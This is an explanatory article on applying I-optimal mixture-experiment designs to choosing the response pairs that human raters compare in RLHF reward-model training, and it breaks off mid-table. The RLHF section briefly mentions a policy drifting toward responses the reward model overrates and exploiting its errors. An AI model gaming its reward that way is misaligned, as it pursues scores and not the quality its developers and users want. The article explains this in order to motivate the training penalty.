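# I-optimal mixture designs for choosing which AI responses human raters compare

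## How do human comparisons train a reward model, and why does the choice of pairs matter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their output. Usually, a paid rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response, so that training can continue without a person reading every answer. Each choice costs money, and someone has to decide which two responses the rater will see.

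Statisticians who plan taste tests of recipes and other blends must also choose which samples people compare. They sometimes use an I-optimal mixture design, a list of comparisons chosen so that the fitted model predicts preference as accurately as possible on average across all the blends the ingredients allow. Whether this method suits AI responses depends first on how a reward model uses a comparison.

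### From one choice to a trained model

Game-playing programs get their reward from the rules, which define a win, but language models mostly have no equivalent. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process without a defined reward. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next word or piece of a word, and the effect of each action is known exactly. No rule scores the finished text for helpfulness or tone, so developers have to estimate the score from human data.

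*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), sets out three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, then train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then optimise the language model against the reward. They use comparisons because, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

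*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response then go into the training set.

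The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers called features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 12,288 in GPT-3), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them as the score. Fitting adjusts the model so that its scores make the raters' choices across the whole dataset as probable as possible. One choice about a president slightly changes the score for that answer and the scores of other answers with similar features.

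In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The distribution of responses that the model gives to a prompt is its policy. Developers choose the policy to maximise

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the fine-tuned model it began as, and τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates and exploit its errors. A badly estimated reward therefore does more damage than a few wrong scores would suggest, since training goes looking for them.

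### The logit model

To get from choices to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one gives each response a hidden value to the rater, its utility U, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

This is the logit model, which for pairs is also called the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Suppose response A has utility 2.0 and response B has 0.8. The difference of 1.2 gives A a 77% chance of being chosen. With equal utilities the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it can be disputed. Lambert notes that preferences drift during labelling and shift with the way a question is framed.

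Adding 100 to every utility gives A 102.0 and B 100.8, but the difference is still 1.2 and A still wins 77% of the time. No number of comparisons can reveal the added 100, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero. A rater who finds both answers excellent can produce exactly the same data as one who finds both dreadful. This does not harm the trained policy. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward/τ) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A constant added to every reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

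Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to solve for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting model's, so this scaled log ratio can replace utility in the logit model.

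### The information in one comparison

Suppose that utility is a weighted sum of the features, U(A) = θ'x, where x is the column of A's features and θ is the column of unknown weights. Let d be A's features minus B's. The utility difference is then θ'd, and the chance p that A wins depends on the two responses only through d.

Let y be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. The log-likelihood of that one choice is

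y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p)d, and substituting it gives the log-likelihood a slope of (y − p)d. Differentiating once more removes y and leaves −p(1 − p)dd'. Fisher information, the usual measure of how far an observation narrows down unknown parameters, is this curvature with its sign reversed:

information = p(1 − p)dd'.

The information matrix is the sum of the contributions from each comparison, and its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. Because the matrix does not depend on y, a planner with a reasonable guess at θ can estimate how informative a comparison will be before any rater sees it.

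The two factors in the formula work against each other. Suppose a single feature has a true weight of 2. How many comparisons does it take to estimate that weight with a standard error of 0.2?

| Difference in the feature | Difference in utility | Chance that the better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.0025 | 10,100 |
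| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.1050 | 240 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0054 | 4,700 |

In the top row, the responses are nearly identical, so the rater chooses almost at random and the outcome hardly depends on the weight. In the bottom row, the responses differ so much that the rater would pick the same winner whether the weight was 2 or 3. The best pair in this example has a utility difference of about 2.4, at which the favourite wins 92% of the time. That is much less evenly matched than the advice to "show raters close calls" would suggest.

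Two responses can have equal utility without being nearly identical. Suppose raters value detail and caution equally, and A has one unit more detail while B has one unit more caution. The utilities are equal, so p is one half and p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25, yet the responses are far apart. Such a pair is very informative about the trade-off between detail and caution. But no number of labels on pairs like this can show whether raters care about either quality, because equal weights of 2 and equal weights of 0 both predict a tie.

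The same limit applies to every single comparison, because dd' carries information in only one direction. GPT-4's answer about the South African president was more up to date than Flan-T5's, but also longer and more hedged, so we can't tell from the rater's choice how much each difference mattered. Separating their effects requires other pairs, such as ones that differ in length but not in accuracy. We therefore need to optimise the whole list of comparisons, and the design criteria differ in which property of the summed matrix they optimise. A D-optimal design minimises the joint uncertainty about the weights, while an I-optimal design minimises the average error of the predictions.

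Raters' choices in ordinary preference data seem to be far from certain. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites 63% agreement between raters on Anthropic's early helpfulness data. If two raters share the same utilities and choose independently, they disagree about a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), so 37% disagreement implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.185, compared with a maximum of 0.25. With such data, a planner has little to gain by looking for more evenly matched pairs. Most of any improvement would have to come from d, through wider feature differences and directions that the existing pairs neglect. This calculation is rough because raters with different tastes would also disagree, and that part of the 37% is not noise in the logit model's sense.

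### Fixed designs and selection in rounds

There is a circularity here. The best pairs depend on p, p depends on θ, and θ is what the labels are for.

A planner can choose the full list of comparisons before labelling starts, either by assuming values for θ (all zeros, for example, which makes every p one half) or by averaging over a range of plausible values. Alternatively, the planner can have raters label some pairs, fit the model, use the fit to pick the next pairs, and repeat. Liu and colleagues list several criteria for picking pairs, including the variance of the estimated reward difference and the expected gain in information. Some methods also choose which rater to ask. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply Fisher information to the last, linear layer of a reward model and conclude that a good set of comparisons covers varied features while keeping reward differences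 moderate, which is broadly consistent with the table above. With a deep network the formula is only a local approximation, and Liu and colleagues warn that nobody has fully studied how good it is.

Unlike a fixed design, adaptive selection can correct a bad initial guess, but it needs a working feedback loop between raters and training code, which commercial labelling makes difficult. According to Lambert's chapter on preference data, vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, a typical contract runs for about six weeks, and buyers must book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Choosing each pair based on the previous answer hardly fits this schedule, but buyers can use earlier labels to choose each week's batch, which is then a fixed design for that week.

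The responses also go out of date. Developers want comparisons between outputs of the model they are training, or a closely related one, and that model writes differently after every round of training. A design that lists particular texts would soon be outdated, but one that specifies features could remain usable if the developer can find new responses with those features.

### What a label costs

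Most developers still train on pairs. Raters may score their preference on a graded scale, which had eight points in Anthropic's early work, but according to Lambert almost everyone then reduces the score to chosen and rejected. Developers mostly hire raters through intermediaries. According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records and compares platforms' policies, workers hired through data platforms do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Little else is public, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He estimates that a smaller data contract costs around $500,000 and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches.

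According to Lambert, a human label for one comparison costs from about $1 to more than $10, while a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30, which is the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset (at least $60,000) divided by its number of samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 a pair for a team of fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. Some developers also need specialists. *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic project that uses feedback from about 1,000 software engineers to improve Claude Code, the company's coding tool. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance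 in early December 2026 at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

How much money a good choice of pairs saves depends on these label prices. At $1.30 a label, the 240 well-chosen comparisons in the table cost about $310 and the 10,100 near-identical ones about $13,000. At $10 a label, they would cost $2,400 and $101,000. With an AI judge at a cent a label, even the 10,100 comparisons would cost only about $100, and a developer might reasonably skip the design.

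Cheap AI labels are thus the main alternative to careful selection of human ones, and so far they have done well. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models with DPO on human or synthetic preferences, and the synthetic data did at least as well on helpfulness at every matched budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never overtook it. An AI judge scored the models, but in a check on 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The experiments varied the source and number of labels but not how the pairs were chosen, so they do not show how well $1,000 of well-chosen human comparisons would perform.

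*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set barely changed performance. With curation, performance rose steadily, and the paper attributes most of the gain to human effort that involved only a couple of per cent of the final data. The curation included checking labels as well as selecting pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from selection.

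## How does an I-optimal design choose which mixtures to compare?

The method comes from mixture experiments. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the inputs in these experiments are non-negative proportions that sum to one, and a common purpose is to predict the response to any combination of the ingredients. For example, a test of fruit punch recipes is a mixture experiment if how much people like the punch depends on the proportions of its ingredients and not on the amount served.

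The set of all possible recipes is a simplex. With two ingredients, it is a line segment with a pure ingredient at each end. With three, it is a triangle. The corners are the pure ingredients, the edges are the two-way blends, and the interior holds the blends of all three. *50 Years of Mixture Experiment Research* (2006) dates statistical work on mixtures from a 1955 article by Claringbold and credits two papers by Henry Scheffé, from 1958 and 1963, with laying the field's foundation. Courcoux and Séménou published the first choice experiment on mixtures in 1997. In it, 60 people each tasted eight pairs of fruit cocktails and picked the better one of each pair.

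### Scheffé's models of a blend

Ordinary regression formulas don't work on proportions. An intercept is redundant, because any constant c equals c(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). Squares are redundant too once the formula contains products, because x₁² = x₁ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃. Scheffé's models leave out both. With utility U as the response, the three common ones are

first-order: U = Σ βᵢxᵢ

second-order: U = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

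special-cubic: U = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ βᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ

where the double subscripts run over every pair of different ingredients and the triple subscripts over every trio.

Each βᵢ is the utility of pure ingredient i. It is not the effect of adding more of that ingredient, since adding one means removing another. The products allow a blend to be better or worse than the average of its parts. Ruseckaite, Goos and Fok (2014), in *Bayesian D-Optimal Choice Designs for Mixtures*, take an example from a study of sweeteners for a sports drink. The ingredients were glycine (x₁), saccharin (x₂) and an enhancer (x₃), the response was the intensity of the sweet aftertaste, and the fitted special-cubic model was

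11.25x₁ + 5.54x₂ + 3.73x₃ + 26.93x₁x₂ + 20.52x₁x₃ + 28.44x₂x₃ − 180.68x₁x₂x₃.

Without the product terms, half glycine and half saccharin would score 8.4, the average of the two pure sweeteners. The x₁x₂ term adds 26.93/4, which brings the score to 15.1. A mixture with a third of each sweetener scores only 8.6 because the last term subtracts 6.7. A first-order model would miss both effects.

Here the response was a score. If people only choose between mixtures, one coefficient drops out of reach. Replacing x₃ by 1 − x₁ − x₂ in the linear part gives

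β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ = β₃ + (β₁ − β₃)x₁ + (β₂ − β₃)x₂.

The constant β₃ is now part of every mixture's utility, so it cannot be estimated from choices. Analysts therefore drop it and estimate β₁ − β₃ and β₂ − β₃ in place of β₁ and β₂. The coefficients of the product terms do not change. When Ruseckaite and colleagues treat the aftertaste score as a utility, the first two coefficients become 7.52 and 1.81, every mixture's utility falls by 3.73, and the pure enhancer has a utility of zero. The model would predict the same choices if they had dropped another ingredient's coefficient instead.

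With three ingredients, this leaves two unknown coefficients in the first-order model, five in the second-order model and six in the special-cubic model. With ten ingredients, it leaves 9, 54 and 174. Conditions outside the recipe, such as the temperature at which a cocktail is served, add more coefficients. Becerra and Goos (2023), in *Bayesian D- and I-optimal designs for choice experiments involving mixtures*, call these conditions process variables and let the effect of temperature depend on the ingredients.

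### D-, G- and I-optimality

Let f(x) be the list of model terms for mixture x, excluding the dropped term. For three ingredients and a second-order model, f(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃). A comparison of mixtures x and z has feature difference d = f(x) − f(z) and adds p(1 − p)dd' to the information matrix M, as any other pair of options does. A good design makes the variances in M⁻¹ small, but there are several reasonable ways to measure the size of that matrix.

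A D-optimal design minimises the determinant of M⁻¹, which shrinks the volume of the joint confidence region for all the coefficients. Huber and Zwerina introduced this criterion to choice experiments in 1996, and Ruseckaite and colleagues were the first to compute D-optimal choice designs for mixtures. The criterion is still common. For example, *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) uses it for surveys of healthcare preferences.

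The other two criteria concern the variance of predictions across the simplex. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance, and an I-optimal design minimises the average. Goos, Jones and Syafitri argued for the average in *I-optimal design of mixture experiments* (2016), because reducing the largest variance often means accepting larger variances over most of the region. For experiments with ratings, G-optimality also adds little to D-optimality. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria lead to the same designs if the planner can divide the budget among mixtures in any proportions.

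Designing mixture experiments for prediction dates back to when the models were introduced. According to Goos and colleagues, Scheffé suggested the variance of the predicted response as a starting point in 1958, and Lambrakis formulated an average-variance criterion ten years later but could not solve it with the computers of the time.

*Bayesian I-optimal designs for choice experiments with mixtures* (Becerra and Goos, 2021) extended I-optimality to choices between mixtures. The usual goal of a mixture experiment is to find the recipe that people like best. That recipe might lie anywhere on the simplex, so predicting well everywhere matters more than estimating individual coefficients such as β₁₂.

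### Deriving the I-criterion

The estimated utility of mixture x is f(x)'θ̂, where θ̂ is the column of estimated coefficients. Its variance is

f(x)'M⁻¹f(x).

To average this over the simplex, we integrate it and divide by the simplex's volume V:

average variance = (1/V) ∫ f(x)'M⁻¹f(x) dx.

The integrand is a single number, so it equals its own trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Matrices inside a trace can move in a cycle without changing the result, which gives

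f(x)'M⁻¹f(x) = tr(M⁻¹f(x)f(x)').

M depends on the comparisons in the design but not on x, so only f(x)f(x)' stays under the integral. The average variance is therefore

tr(M⁻¹W), with W = (1/V) ∫ f(x)f(x)' dx.

M depends on which comparisons the raters see, while the moment matrix W depends on where the planner wants accurate predictions. The planner can average uniformly over the simplex, but other weightings lead to other designs.

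For the uniform case, each entry of W is the average of a product of powers of proportions, which has an exact formula:

∫ x₁^p₁ x₂^p₂ … x_q^p_q dx = Γ(p₁ + 1)Γ(p₂ + 1)…Γ(p_q + 1) / Γ(q + p₁ + … + p_q).

For a whole number n, Γ(n + 1) is n factorial, so with three ingredients the integral for the entry x₁² is 2!/4! = 1/12. The volume V is 1/(q − 1)!, or one half for three ingredients, so the average is 1/6. Becerra and Goos leave V out because a constant volume doesn't affect which design is best.

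### Why average over utilities?

An I-criterion for choices could also average the variance of the predicted choice probabilities. Kessels and colleagues did this in 2009 for products with categorical attributes, such as brand. Becerra and Goos argue against it for mixtures because the variance of a predicted probability has no exact formula, so the planner must approximate it. The average of that approximation over the simplex has no exact formula either. The moment matrix would also depend on the unknown coefficients, so a computer would have to recalculate it for every set of coefficient values the planner considers possible.

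Their last and more fundamental reason is that a mixture has a choice probability only against particular alternatives. The planner would have to decide how many alternatives to include and which ones, and would have no good reason to prefer one answer. Utility seems to avoid this problem, since the mixture with the highest utility is the most likely to be chosen whatever the alternatives are.

Still, there is a reason to measure errors in probabilities rather than utilities. Suppose we misjudge a utility difference by 0.5. If the two mixtures are really tied, we might predict a 62% chance for one of them when the truth is 50%. If the true difference is 5, we might predict 98.9% when the truth is 99.3%. The utility criterion treats these errors as equal, though the second hardly matters for forecasting choices. That smaller error can matter to someone who uses the utilities themselves, such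 as a developer training a policy on a reward model.

### An example with two ingredients

Call the ingredients A and B, let x be the proportion of A, and use the second-order model. After dropping B's coefficient we have f(x) = (x, x(1 − x)), so

U(x) = θ₁x + θ₂x(1 − x).

The first coefficient is the advantage of pure A over pure B, and the second measures the benefit of blending, which is θ₂/4 for a half-and-half blend. If the planner doesn't know what people like and assumes that all utilities are equal, every p is one half and p(1 − p) is 1/4.

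Raters compare pure A with pure B for a share w of the labels. For half of the remaining labels, they compare the half-and-half blend with pure A, and for the other half, they compare it with pure B.

| Comparison | Share of labels | d | dd' |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | w | (1, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Blend against A | (1 − w)/2 | (−1/2, 1/4) | [1/4, −1/8; −1/8, 1/16] |
| Blend against B | (1 − w)/2 | (1/2, 1/4) | [1/4, 1/8; 1/8, 1/16] |

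When we weight the matrices in the last column by their shares and add them up, the entries of −1/8 and 1/8 cancel. Multiplying by 1/4 gives the information per label:

M = diag((1 + 3w)/16, (1 − w)/64),

where diag(a, b) is a matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. More comparisons of A with B improve the estimate of θ₁ and worsen that of θ₂. At w = 1 the raters never taste a blend, and θ₂ is impossible to estimate.

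The Gamma formula gives the moment matrix W = [1/3, 1/12; 1/12, 1/30]. With N labels, the average variance is then

(1/N) × [16/(3(1 + 3w)) + 32/(15(1 − w))],

which is smallest at w = 0.30, where it equals 5.85/N. But this figure has an odd feature. At x = 0 both terms of f(x) are zero, so the estimated utility of pure B is zero and so is its variance, no matter how few people have tasted it.

### The choice of reference

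Dropping B's coefficient sets the utility of pure B to zero. Every other utility is then a difference from pure B, and 5.85/N is the average variance of those differences. Choosing a different reference point changes the matrix, the best design and the reported variance. For example, measuring all utilities from the half-and-half blend replaces f(x) with f(x) − f(1/2) and gives the middle row of this table.

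| Utilities measured from | Moment matrix | Best share w | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure B | [1/3, 1/12; 1/12, 1/30] | 0.30 | 5.85/N |
| Half-and-half blend | diag(1/12, 1/80) | 0.24 | 1.83/N |
| Average of all blends | diag(1/12, 1/180) | 0.37 | 1.20/N |

The people, the labels and the model are the same in all three rows. Only the arbitrary zero point has moved.

The last row removes the dependence by centring W. We subtract from f(x) its average over the simplex, which here is (1/2, 1/6), and obtain

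W = diag(1/3 − 1/4, 1/30 − 1/36) = diag(1/12, 1/180).

The off-diagonal entries are zero because 1/12 − (1/2)(1/6) = 0. Changing the reference adds the same constant to f(x) at every x, and subtracting the average removes it. Dropping A's coefficient instead of B's also re-expresses the coefficients, but the resulting changes in M and the centred W cancel in the trace.

The centred criterion also applies directly to choices between blends. If we draw two blends at random from the simplex and predict the difference between their utilities, the average variance of that prediction is exactly twice the centred tr(M⁻¹W). The criterion therefore uses every blend as an opponent, with equal weight.

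With the centred matrix, the average variance is

(1/N) × [4/(3(1 + 3w)) + 16/(45(1 − w))].

It is smallest, at 1.196/N, when w = 0.37. With 300 labels, the planner would request about 111 comparisons of A with B and 94 or 95 of the blend with each pure ingredient. The predicted utility difference between two random blends would then have a typical error of about 0.09. Near a tie, an error of that size shifts the predicted choice probability by about two percentage points.

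A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which is proportional to (1 + 3w)(1 − w). The maximum is at w = 1/3, which gives all three comparisons an equal share. The average variance is then 1.200/N, only 0.3% above the minimum, so an I-optimal design would save about three labels in a thousand. The two designs perform almost equally well here because the average variance changes little near its minimum. Even at w = 0.5, it is only 4% above the minimum. Omitting the comparison of A with B raises it by 41%.

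The two criteria would differ more if people rated the drinks instead of comparing them. Goos and colleagues found that, for ratings of two-ingredient drinks, the I-optimal design assigns half of the ratings to the blend and a quarter to each pure ingredient. This gives an average variance of 2.13/N when each rating has an error variance of one. The D-optimal design splits the ratings equally among the three drinks, which gives 2.40/N, or 12.5% more. These figures use the uncentred matrix, which is correct for ratings because they have a real zero point.

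Becerra and Goos also use the uncentred matrix for choices, and this seems to affect their designs. For the fruit cocktails, they drop the coefficient of the third ingredient, lemon juice. The most lemony cocktail allowed appears in nine of the 16 pairs in their I-optimal design, but in only three pairs in their D-optimal design, which doesn't depend on the choice of reference. The I-optimal design's emphasis on that cocktail makes sense if the planner wants to know how every other cocktail compares with it, but a manufacturer looking for the best cocktail doesn't need to know that. The reference may not explain the whole imbalance, because their assumptions about people's tastes also treat the ingredients differently. Still, it affects how we should interpret the gains they report over D-optimal designs, since they measure prediction variance from the same reference.

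### Why the planner needs a prior

The example assumed for simplicity that all utilities are equal, but this is rarely plausible, and the best design depends on it. Suppose instead that pure A has a utility 3 higher than pure B and that blending has no effect of its own. Raters would then pick A over B 95% of the time, so that comparison provides little information. The half-and-half blend differs in utility from each pure ingredient by only 1.5. Relative to A against B, comparisons with the blend are more than three times as informative about the utility difference as they were when utilities were equal. The best share of comparisons to give to A against B falls from 37% to zero.

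Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is optimal for one assumed set of utilities. Such a design can do badly if the assumption is wrong. In the example, wrongly assuming a difference of 3 when people are indifferent gives an average variance 41% above the minimum, while the opposite mistake gives one 7% above it. If we treat the two cases as equally likely and minimise the average of the two criteria, the best share is about a quarter, and the average variance is only about 3% above the minimum in either case.

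The criterion for a Bayesian optimal design is the average of tr(M⁻¹W) over a prior distribution, which describes the planner's beliefs about the coefficients before the experiment. In practice, a computer draws possible sets of coefficients from the prior, calculates tr(M⁻¹W) for each set and takes the mean. Ruseckaite and colleagues use 128 Halton draws, as do Becerra and Goos. These draws spread evenly over the prior, so far fewer are needed than with random sampling. W does not depend on the coefficients, so the computer calculates it only once.

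The design depends on the scale of the assumed utilities as well as their order. In the sweetener model of Ruseckaite and colleagues, utilities run from 0 to 11.7, so the odds that people choose the best mixture over the worst are more than 100,000 to 1. The locally D-optimal design for these values mostly pairs mixtures of similar utility, because choices between mixtures of very different utility would be almost entirely predictable. When the researchers shrink all the coefficients until the odds of choosing the best over the worst fall to 3.8 to 1, the design becomes more like the one for indifferent raters.

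Priors can come from a small pilot experiment, earlier data or the opinions of people who know the product. For the cocktails, Ruseckaite and colleagues derived the prior by reanalysing the choices from the 1997 tasting. Its mean for the first coefficient is 1.36 and its standard deviation is about 2.5, so it leaves open whether people prefer the most mango-rich cocktail to the most lemony one.

A prior can also accidentally depend on which ingredient is the reference. Ruseckaite and colleagues advise planners to state their beliefs about all the original coefficients before converting them into differences. If β₁, β₂ and β₃ are independent and each has variance κ, then β₁ − β₃ and β₂ − β₃ each have variance 2κ, and they have covariance κ because both contain β₃. A planner who made the two differences independent would treat the third ingredient differently from the others. Centring W likewise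 keeps the criterion from depending on the reference.

### How a computer searches for the design

Even a small design of 16 pairs of three-ingredient mixtures has 64 numbers to choose, because each of the 32 mixtures has two free proportions. No formula gives the best values, so the usual method is coordinate exchange, which improves one number at a time.

The computer starts with a random design. It tries different proportions of the first ingredient in the first mixture of the first pair, holding the other mixtures fixed, and keeps the proportion that gives the lowest value of the criterion. It does the same for each remaining ingredient, then for the other mixture in the pair, and then for every other pair. It repeats this process until a complete pass through the design brings no improvement.

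Proportions have to sum to one, so changing one of them means changing others. The algorithm moves along the Cox direction, which keeps the remaining ingredients in the same ratio to each other. If ingredient i goes from xᵢ to xᵢ + Δ, every other proportion becomes

xₖ × (1 − Δ/(1 − xᵢ)).

In a drink with 50% mango, 30% lemon and 20% blackcurrant, raising mango to 60% multiplies the other two by 0.8, which gives 24% lemon and 16% blackcurrant, still in a ratio of three to two. If the drink is pure mango, the other two have no ratio to preserve, so the algorithm splits any reduction in mango equally between them.

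The search can get stuck in a design that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. Researchers therefore repeat it from many starting points. Becerra and Goos use 80 random starts for each of their three-ingredient designs and recommend more for larger problems. Ruseckaite and colleagues use 1,000 starts, which they create by randomly pairing the mixtures that would be D-optimal for ratings. Starting from these mixtures saves considerable computing time.

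I-optimal designs may be somewhat easier to find than D-optimal ones. Gullion and Walsh (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of greediness on the efficacy of exchange algorithms*, ran coordinate exchange 10,000 times on each of 21 standard design problems and compared it with particle swarm optimisation, which searches more globally. Particle swarm found D-optimal designs clearly more often in problems with one or two factors. For I-optimality, the two methods did about equally well at finding highly efficient designs, so the researchers suspect that the I-criterion has fewer local optima where a search can get stuck. Their problems involved ordinary regression with independent factors, so the result may not apply to choices between mixtures.

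*Optimal designs for mixture choice experiments by simulated annealing* (Mao and Kessels, 2025) proposes an algorithm that sometimes accepts a worse design to escape a local optimum. It can start more slowly than coordinate exchange but generally finds better designs after a reasonable running time.

A search can also improve the two-ingredient example, which restricted raters to a half-and-half blend. Goos and colleagues check their designs with an equivalence theorem, and by the same reasoning a choice design is optimal for the assumed utilities only if

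p(1 − p)d'M⁻¹WM⁻¹d ≤ tr(M⁻¹W)

for every possible pair. The left side shows how useful extra labels on that pair would be. At w = 0.37, with the centred matrix, all three comparisons in the example give 1.20, the same as the right side. But pure B against a blend with 60% A gives 1.26, so the planner should move some labels there.

For indifferent raters, the best design compares each pure ingredient with a blend that contains about 62% of the other one, and uses a quarter of the labels to compare A with B. This lowers the average variance to 1.15/N, about 4% less than with the half-and-half blend. The D-optimal design uses nearly the same blends and comes within 1% of this value, so the two criteria still give similar designs when the search has more freedom. The uneven blend works better because a mixture with 62% A is further from pure B than an even one, but still contains enough B to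 show whether blending helps.

The cocktail designs that Becerra and Goos computed contain many pairs of this kind. Several compare a corner of the triangle with a blend that is 58% to 65% one other ingredient. The two cocktails in a pair also tend to lie further apart in the I-optimal design than in the D-optimal one. In both designs the median p(1 − p) is about 0.17, so the expected favourite in a typical pair wins about 78% of the time. The search gives up some of the balance in Huber and Zwerina's recommended pairs, which have nearly equal utilities, to put more distance between the recipes.

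## How well have I-optimal mixture designs performed in tests?

Most of the evidence comes from calculation. Researchers compute an I-optimal design and an alternative design for the same product, then work out how precisely each would let them predict utility. Two studies of training data for language models add simulated and real experiments, but they measure test scores and losses, not human choices.

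### Cocktails and sweeteners

The 1997 fruit cocktail tasting used seven cocktails, which make 21 possible pairs, and produced 480 choices. Every cocktail contained at least 30% mango juice, 15% blackcurrant syrup and 10% lemon juice, so no corner of the triangle was a pure ingredient. The corner with the most lemon juice, for example, was 55% lemon juice.

Using a prior based on those choices, Becerra and Goos computed new designs of 16 pairs for the special-cubic model. They then calculated each design's prediction variance across the whole triangle, averaged over the prior. The median was about 1.55 for the I-optimal design, about 3 for the D-optimal one, and 3.2 for an earlier D-optimal design for the same experiment. The I-optimal design also had a substantially lower maximum variance.

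These figures assume one choice per pair. If 30 people judged all 16 pairs, giving 480 choices as in 1997, the medians would fall to about 0.05 and 0.10. The typical error in a predicted utility would be 0.23 with the I-optimal design and 0.32 with the D-optimal one. Near a tie, these errors would shift a predicted choice probability by about six and eight percentage points, respectively. The D-optimal design would need about 930 choices to match the I-optimal design with 480.

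The second example, the sports drink sweetener, used only seven pairs to estimate six coefficients. Becerra and Goos held the expected tastes fixed and varied the planner's uncertainty about them by giving each of the original coefficients a variance of 0.5, 5, 10 or 30. The I-optimal design had a much lower prediction variance at all four levels, and its advantage grew with the uncertainty.

At the highest level of prior uncertainty, the utility difference between pure glycine and the pure enhancer has a standard deviation of 7.7. In about half of the draws from that prior, one of the two would win more than 99% of the time, so comparing them would reveal almost nothing. The planner doesn't know in advance which pairs will be this lopsided, so the design needs informative pairs for many possible sets of tastes. As the uncertainty rose, the mixtures in both designs spread over more of the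 triangle, and the two mixtures within each pair moved closer together.

In 2023 Becerra and Goos added process variables. For cocktails served at different temperatures, with 140 pairs, the median variance was about 10.9 for the I-optimal design and 21.6 for the D-optimal one. The ratio is again about two to one, but both variances are far higher than before, despite almost nine times as many pairs. The prior probably explains the higher variances. It came from a 2019 tasting in which 35 people judged four pairs each, but that tasting did not vary the temperature, so the researchers simulated its effect. On average, their prior gives a cocktail at one end of the temperature range a utility 38.5 higher than the same cocktail at the other end. A difference that large implies odds of more than 10^16 to 1 that a drinker would prefer the first cocktail, which is unrealistic for a change in temperature.

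They also designed an experiment on fish patties made from three species, with oven temperature, oven time and frying time as process variables. No preference data existed, so they treated measured firmness as utility. The I-optimal design again had much lower variance at every level of uncertainty.

The I-optimal design was bound to do well, because it minimises average prediction variance and the researchers scored it on prediction variance, using the same prior that had guided the search. The size of the gap is still informative, because the gap in the earlier two-ingredient example was only 0.3%. But the researchers didn't test what happens when the prior or the utility model is wrong, and nobody tasted the new pairs to see whether they led to a better cocktail. The new pairs would also be harder to serve than the original seven drinks. Becerra and Goos note that an experiment with 40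 different mixtures is much more difficult to organise than one with 20.

### How the choice of reference affects the score

Another reason for caution is that Becerra and Goos measure every prediction variance relative to a reference mixture, which for the cocktails is the drink with the most lemon.

For example, suppose that raters compare blends of A, B and C, that utility is first-order and that the planner assumes all utilities are equal. The most informative comparisons are then between pure ingredients. A D-optimal design gives a third of the labels to each of the three pairs. If C is the reference and the moment matrix is left uncentred, the I-optimal design gives half of the labels to A against C, half to B against C and none to A against B.

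| Design | Average variance, measured from C | Average variance, centred | Variance of the difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 3.33/N | 0.67/N | 8/N |
| I-optimal, uncentred | 2.67/N | 0.89/N | 16/N |

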